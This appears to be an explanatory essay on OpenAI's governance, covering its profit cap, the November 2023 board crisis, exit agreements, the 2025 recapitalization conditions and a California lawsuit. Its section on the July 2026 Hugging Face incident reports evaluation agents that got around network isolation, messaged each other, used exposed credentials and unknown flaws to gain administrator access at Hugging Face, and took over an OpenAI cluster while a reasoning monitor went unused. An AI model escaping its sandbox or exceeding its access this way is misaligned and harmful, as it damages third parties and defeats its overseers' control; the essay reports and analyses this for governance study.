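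A controller with good motives may still be poorly informed. A director who holds no shares and receives a flat fee has no financial reason to approve a dangerous release, but also no financial reason to spend days studying the test results. Paying the director for each problem found would reward trivial objections. Paying for a clean record would reward weak evidence of careful review, because disasters are rare even when review is poor. Careful review would still depend largely on the director's professional pride, reputation and concern for the outcome, and on access to the same information as the developer's staff.

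## OpenAI to 2024: capped profits and a nonprofit board

From 2019, OpenAI limited what its investors and staff could earn and left final decisions to a nonprofit board, most of whose directors had no financial stake. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, more than donors were likely to give, so they set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control.

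### The profit cap

OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could each earn up to an agreed limit, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples. According to *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of documented concerns about the company, the cap was meant to send the proceeds to humanity if OpenAI built AI that could do all human work. The cap determined who would get the money but did not set any standard for how carefully the company had to work.

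Other terms dealt with control. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's charter, a statement of its mission, ahead of their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to a comment on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*.

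Exhibits from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show who accepted these terms. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* lists $50 million each from the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, $20 million from the university, and smaller sums from two other investors. The investment looked so risky that Vinod Khosla sent his fund's investors a letter of apology (Fortune, 2026).

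The exhibits list a "target redemption" value of $2 billion for the university's stake. This is probably the cap, since it is exactly 100 times the investment. The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* instead treats it as an estimate of what the stake will be worth when OpenAI lists its shares.

Under the 2019 terms, if the university's share of the profits came to $500 million, the university would keep it all. If its share came to $5 billion, the university would keep $2 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion. If OpenAI failed, the university would lose its $20 million.

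### What the cap did to risk-taking

A cap on pay can make a manager more cautious, as the earlier example of share options showed, but only when the manager's pay is near the cap. Suppose OpenAI can either proceed cautiously or take a gamble that is equally likely to triple the value of the university's stake or wipe it out.

| Value of the stake if OpenAI is cautious | Value if the gamble succeeds | Average from gambling, without a cap | Average from gambling, with a $2 billion cap |
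|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $2 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

Without a cap, a university that cared only about the average payoff would always prefer the gamble. With the cap, it would prefer the gamble only if the cautious course was worth less than $1 billion, or 50 times its investment. A cap of seven times the investment would lower that threshold to 3.5 times.

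An investor near the cap prefers caution only to protect its own gains, so the cap gives it no reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

The nonprofit had the opposite financial interest. In the last row, it gets nothing if OpenAI is cautious, but the gamble gives it an even chance of $4 billion. So the cap moved some of the reward for gambling from the investors to the body that was supposed to restrain them. The directors had no shares and could not keep this money themselves, but they might still have wanted it for the nonprofit's mission.

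### How the terms changed

The cap multiples fell as OpenAI became less risky. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, notes that Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. Microsoft's cap was about seven times its investment. In January 2023 Microsoft's president told its board to expect $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's account of the trial.

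A later change loosened the cap. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Microsoft's cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid the full amount. Four such increases would have raised the cap from $92 billion to about $191 billion.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder. The nonprofit's share of the $275 billion was $6.08 billion, or about 2%. If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion, the remainder would have been $725 billion. But if every limit had risen by 20% four times before OpenAI paid anything, the remainder would have been only about $430 billion.

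The yearly increase in the cap might have favoured safety by giving investors a reason to wait. An investor that is sure of reaching a fixed cap wants to reach it quickly, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, $2 billion in five years' time is worth only $1.24 billion today. If the cap grows by 20% a year, the same investor gains by waiting, provided that the company's profits keep up. Nothing in the trial evidence suggests that this was the reason for the change, and the nonprofit bore the cost. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 recapitalization, which gave investors ordinary shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

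### What Open Philanthropy and Microsoft got for their money

Two years before the cap, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI's safety work without any claim on its profits. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money.

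Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, which gave him a large share of the votes. OpenAI announced that its board had four members after Musk left in February 2018, so Karnofsky held a quarter of the votes. The board had eight directors by March 2019, and Karnofsky left in 2021. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but outsiders can't easily tell because boards deliberate in private.

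Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI did not need the money and that its real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. If so, Open Philanthropy had obtained its seat partly by lending OpenAI its reputation, and criticising OpenAI later would have meant admitting a mistake. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Personal ties like these can give a director better information, but they also make it harder to confront the people concerned.

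Microsoft got commercial rights instead of a board seat. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and gave OpenAI a discount on computing, Quartz (2026) reported. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3. The 2023 agreement added exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and allowed Microsoft to place 20 engineers inside the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged that this made one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. These engineers could watch the work itself, while an ordinary investor's observer would only see board papers a few times a year.

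The extent of Microsoft's access caused friction from the beginning. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, reports that some members of Dario Amodei's team thought the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more than Altman had told them it would.

The main limit on Microsoft's rights concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license even this technology if licensing it went against the mission. OpenAI later stated on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not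 cover AGI.

There was no agreed test for AGI, so the arrangement relied on a control right: the board would decide whether AGI had been reached. This also gave Microsoft a financial interest, worth billions of dollars, in who sat on the board. The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's access may have weakened by 2023. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out that the agreement of that year extended Microsoft's access to AGI.

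### November 2023

By November 2023 the board was down to six members. Three were insiders: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University. The outsiders held no equity and needed one more vote for a majority. Sutskever provided it, although he had a large financial stake in the company, worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

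Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled 52 pages of evidence accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to CBS News, Toner testified that no single event was decisive and that the pattern included resistance to the board's oversight.

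The directors had also lacked information. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) coverage of her testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Murati testified that this was untrue.

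On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The announcement named Murati as interim chief executive and said that Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), Brockman quit the same day and three more people followed, including the director of research. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had received no warning, said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

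By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new Microsoft company that could hire OpenAI's staff. He testified that he did not want them to start a rival firm or scatter to other employers. The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever was "not excited" by the idea of merging with Anthropic, and no merger followed.

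Murati spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and Microsoft told OpenAI's other employees that it had jobs for them too.

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

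The employees had money at stake because Altman's dismissal put a planned sale of their equity in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of equity could expect to do so if Altman returned, but might get much less under a board in conflict with its staff. The profit cap did little to weaken this incentive, because it limited only the largest gains and did not reduce the value of a sale at the current price. Signing also carried little risk, since Microsoft had promised jobs and the company could hardly punish nearly everyone. Many employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence, and we cannot tell from the number of signatures how many signed for money.

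Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The sale of employees' equity went ahead early that year.

Microsoft helped choose the new directors, though it still had no vote. Nadella acknowledged objecting to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Most of the people he proposed were general business leaders, because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Microsoft also gained a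 non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Why the board gave way

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overruled them. They backed down because otherwise they would have been running a company with almost no staff. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. It made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. This suggests that formal control over a developer means little when the people who build the models can leave together and an investor has the computers and money to take them in. TIME reported that worried investors and customers of Anthropic asked that same weekend whether it could happen there.

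Another explanation is the directors' own conduct. Nadella called it "amateur city" and complained that he never got a straight answer about why they had fired Altman. He was not a neutral judge, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, also criticised how the old one had acted. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the old board rushed its decision without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not made it necessary, and that the cause was a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety.

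The revolt probably spread so fast because the board explained its decision poorly. The directors had 52 pages of evidence, but they gave employees only one vague sentence to justify removing a popular chief executive. The poor explanation is a weaker account of why Murati and Sutskever both wanted Altman back within days. They knew the case against him better than almost anyone, and Sutskever had written it down. Both said they feared the company would fall apart. In June 2026 Murati still thought it probably would have without Altman.

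But their fear depended on what everyone else would do, which a better explanation could have changed. If the board had won over Murati before it acted and given the staff a few concrete examples, perhaps a third of them would have refused to sign. Microsoft could then have taken many of OpenAI's people, but the board might have kept a working company. The two accounts are therefore compatible. The directors' mistakes gave the staff a reason to unite, and Microsoft's offer and the pending share sale made it easy to do so. A more skilful board would have had a better chance of succeeding, but it would still have faced Microsoft and the share sale.

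The board's defeat is weaker evidence about what would happen if directors blocked a dangerous model, because they had dismissed the chief executive without pointing to an unsafe product. Employees who had seen alarming test results might have sided with the directors, particularly if the delay was short and their equity kept its value. But a veto on a profitable release might also have provoked the same revolt sooner.

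### The exit agreements

Employee equity also worked against oversight. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who quit OpenAI that month, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Departing researchers like Leike are among the few people who can tell a board, a regulator or the public what happens inside a developer. That same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

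A clawback lets a company take back pay already awarded or vested. Boards normally want one to punish misconduct discovered later. OpenAI's version rewarded former employees for not criticising the company in public, which is easy to verify. A contract that paid them for raising well-founded safety concerns would have been much harder to write.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign away his right to speak freely about the company, although he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

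Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published documents from the company that managed the employees' equity. The documents bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' holdings or shut them out of share sales. Being shut out could cost a former employee almost as much as cancellation, because equity in a private company is hard to sell any other way.

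The power could have had an effect even though OpenAI never used it. A former employee with $2 million of equity who saw a 10% chance of losing it by speaking out would face an expected cost of $200,000. People who kept quiet for this reason left no record of it, so nobody can say how much information the agreements kept from the board or the public.

Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork, and released people who had already signed those terms, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. In June it agreed to let former employees take part in share sales on the same terms as current ones. In July whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from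 taking concerns to regulators.

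## OpenAI since 2025: conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit board still legally controlled the business after the revolt of November 2023, but in 2024 the company proposed to end that control. Because charitable assets were at stake, it needed two attorneys general not to object: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

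OpenAI dropped its first plan in May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, and proposed instead to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. That September the attorneys general wrote to the company about the suicide of a California teenager who had had long conversations with ChatGPT. They warned that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, as WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported. In late October both agreed not to object to the new plan, in return for conditions.

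### From capped profits to ordinary shares

The recapitalization gave investors and employees ordinary shares with no limit on what they could earn. By OpenAI's figures, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

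The foundation gave up most of its claim on an extreme success for a much larger share of a moderate one, so whether this was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out, and everything after that. With 26% of the shares, it would get about $72 billion of the first $275 billion. The two arrangements break even if OpenAI pays out roughly $363 billion in total. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $731 billion under the old terms and would get $260 billion under the new ones. If the caps had first risen by 20% four times, the break-even point would have been around $750 billion.

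The change also altered who gains from taking risks. Investors used to have a reason to be cautious as their returns neared the cap. Without a cap, a gamble that might triple the company's value attracts them however large the company is. The foundation used to collect everything above the caps, which gave it a strong interest in such gambles. It now has the same financial interest as any other shareholder, so it has no special financial reason to restrain investors.

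Microsoft's terms also changed in October 2025. Previously, OpenAI's board would have decided when the company had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence would have stopped covering new models. Under the new agreement, a panel of independent experts has to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products run until 2032 even if that happens sooner. OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieved by then. What OpenAI's directors decide about AGI now has much less effect on how much money Microsoft makes.

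### The conditions

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) contains the fullest version of the conditions. Jennings's statement lists much the same ones.

| Condition | What OpenAI agreed to | Can an outsider verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company's board | The foundation alone appoints the directors, and it can remove them | Yes, from the charter and the list of directors |
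| Mission-only duty | On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The clause, yes; the directors' reasoning, no |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds | The power, yes; its use, only if OpenAI discloses it |
| Nonprofit-only directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director sit only on the foundation's board | Yes, by comparing the two boards |
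| Notice | The foundation tells Bonta 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker voting rights for itself or a move out of California | Yes, since changes of this kind rarely stay secret |
| Meetings | Directors on the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Bonta's office knows whether they met, but not what they left out |

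The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake, and its board could decide to give those shares up. In the memorandum, the word "sole" applies to the power to appoint directors but not to the power to remove them, so the text doesn't rule out other shareholders voting a director out.

The mission-only duty is stricter than the balancing duty at other public benefit corporations. It stops OpenAI's directors from citing lost revenue as a reason to release a model that may be unsafe, which directors elsewhere could do. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that an early release serves it because a delay would hold up medical research or let a less careful rival take the lead. The director could also bring revenue back in as a way to pay for safety work. It is also unclear which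 decisions count as safety matters. Whether to release a model that helps design weapons clearly is one, but how to split computing power between safety research and new products may or may not be.

OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board in September 2024 (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The memorandum adds a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security, and Bonta's office gets a copy of the contract. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the safety information its directors receive. This is considerably better access than one director had in November 2022, when that director learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

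The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the memorandum. The agreement ends only if both sides consent, and it sets no penalty for a breach. The notice period gives Bonta three weeks to examine a deal and prepare a lawsuit, but no power to block the deal himself. The foundation must pay for the experts he hires to review such a deal, but it need not pay for experts to check what the company tells him about its models at the quarterly meetings.

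### Two boards with mostly the same members

Critics marked the first anniversary with *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page that grades the company on its commitments. The page is advocacy, and several of its claims are wrong or overstated when checked against the documents. But its main complaint, about overlapping boards, is correct. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026.

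One advantage of this arrangement is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early. The old board's ignorance of those plans was one of its weaknesses. But when the foundation reviews the company, nine of its 11 directors are judging a business they also direct. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the duties they owe to each board.

The foundation appointed the second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains an adviser to the US government's centre for testing AI models, but takes no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

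*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, which is fair as a count of seats. California's text could even be read as requiring someone already on the nonprofit's board in 2025 to leave the company's board, because it specifies "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Delaware's wording requires only that two directors not be on the company's board, and Christiano's arrival clearly satisfies that.

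In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment fits Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, in which a firm benefits from hiring someone who cares more about the poorly measured goal than it does, although he has one vote in 11 rather than a manager's authority. Christiano also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

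### What Musk v. Altman revealed

Much of what outsiders know about the directors' other business interests comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding mission when they restructured it for profit. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI told both attorneys general before the trial that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion from the foundation, and that this would effectively cripple it. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the recapitalization stood.

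The evidence that came out was still awkward for the board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. His largest stake, roughly $1.7 billion, is in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Altman gave up the chair of Helion's board in March 2026, as the talks became public. He, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a contract from OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion, while a January headline in The American Bazaar put it at $10 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, runs Sierra, a software company and OpenAI business partner.

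Such holdings bear on safety because a chipmaker earns more when its customers train and run more models. The Decoder reported that D'Angelo was one of the Safety and Security Committee's four members in 2024. No evidence has emerged that his Cerebras shares affected anything the committee did, but the memorandum does little about such conflicts. It requires most of the company's directors to be independent and lets the board decide which of them are. A rule barring committee members from owning shares in OpenAI's suppliers would have been stricter and much easier to enforce, because a court can establish whether someone owns shares.

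### The disbanded safety teams

*OpenAI Report Card* also needs correction on safety staff. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring, but further down the page it gives the period as roughly two years. In fact, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024, and Mission Alignment and Preparedness in 2026.

OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic only that February to lead Preparedness, the team responsible for catastrophic risks. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. *OpenAI Report Card* says the team was disbanded just before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. But a summary of press coverage in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates this to August and says OpenAI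 gave the team's duties to other groups.

Dissolving a team does not necessarily reduce the amount of work done. Researchers who work alongside the engineers training a model may catch problems that a separate team would hear about late, but they may find it harder to object when their manager has a launch date to meet. Outsiders can confirm that the team is gone but not how much work its successors do. No condition in the memorandum requires OpenAI to keep a separate team.

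The page also alleges that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement. The company may have changed other texts, but the memorandum fixed the mission as it was worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation in October 2025. The company cannot amend its own version of the mission without the foundation's consent and notice to Bonta.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of the new arrangement came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards in its public products to see their full ability. The models ran as a large number of separate agents, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet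 or with one another.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They could install software through an internal server, and they used that server to message each other and send requests to the internet. Those that were stuck on tasks went looking for the answers. On 10 July one of them collected 14 login credentials that people had left exposed online. The credentials were for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days the agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access to several of its clusters. On 19 July they took full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

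OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and crashed the server, security staff opened an incident. They repaired the server and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

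A veto over releases could not have prevented any of this. The memorandum also gives the Safety and Security Committee authority over how OpenAI develops models, so the committee could have insisted beforehand that the company monitor its internal tests. But it would have needed to know that the monitoring had a gap, and in early July even the staff handling the outage did not have all the facts.

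### What the committee has stopped

There is no public evidence that the committee has ever stopped or delayed a model. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

After the break-in, OpenAI said it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". According to OpenAI (2026), the company also regularly briefed the committee on new controls that slowed its research. Soon afterwards, it paused the reinforcement learning of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The August account attributes both steps to the company, not to the committee.

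The same goes for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a detailed Greek retelling of the original Wall Street Journal report, also attributes it to "the company". Neither mentions the committee. Management most likely made the decision, perhaps with the committee's knowledge. The cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reuse the model's base for further training and later GPT-6 models, which would preserve part of its investment.

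The safety committee may be active even though it has no recorded vetoes. If managers know which models it would reject, they will hold them back before it votes, so a strong committee would have no more vetoes on record than a weak one. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing how many models the committee reviewed each year and how often it demanded changes. The memorandum does not require this. Bonta's office can meet twice a year with the directors on the Mission & Strategy Committee, rather than those on the safety committee.

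It is also unclear whether the committee has enough help. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. The memorandum does not require the foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it does. Instead, the memorandum requires the company to lend any employees and services that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore get staff for the committee by asking, but these would be the company's own employees.

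### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the start of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

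On 16 November California's attorney general sued both the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure is OpenAI's own count, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

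The two sides disagree about who noticed the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own security alert went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack, and that its staff connected the two the next day. The complaint also quotes a warning about imminent loss of control, which it attributes to current and former employees. The warning matches, word for word, a statement by Christiano, who sits on the board of one of the defendants.

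OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

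Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use against any company. The penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, they would owe $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about eight minutes. A different count could produce a much larger sum. More important, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

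These claims are easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only duty, which would require a judge to decide whether a director gave stockholders' interests too much weight. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring with records of what it monitored, and a break-in leaves evidence on servers. But such a case can begin only after something has gone wrong. If Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas is true, it also reflects badly on the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised to give his office timely information about its operations.

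### The postponed share listing

Critics had wanted Bonta to act earlier. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project asked him to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI listed its shares. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but on 11 September Altman ruled one out for that year. He said that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He wanted to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate. In the same interview he said it was unacceptable to have a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

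Safety was probably not the only reason OpenAI delayed its listing. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, possibly earlier if business went well. According to the Financial Express, revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the operating loss grew by about a third, to $12.3 billion. These results disappointed shareholders, who had hoped OpenAI would gain on Anthropic more quickly before a listing, and might well have led the company to wait even without safety concerns.

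OpenAI could afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion from private investors in March, which Friar said "gives us flexibility". That money would cover operating losses at the second quarter's rate for about two and a half years. It would last longer if the losses are counted without share-based pay, which uses no cash, and run out sooner if losses keep growing or OpenAI spends heavily on data centres.

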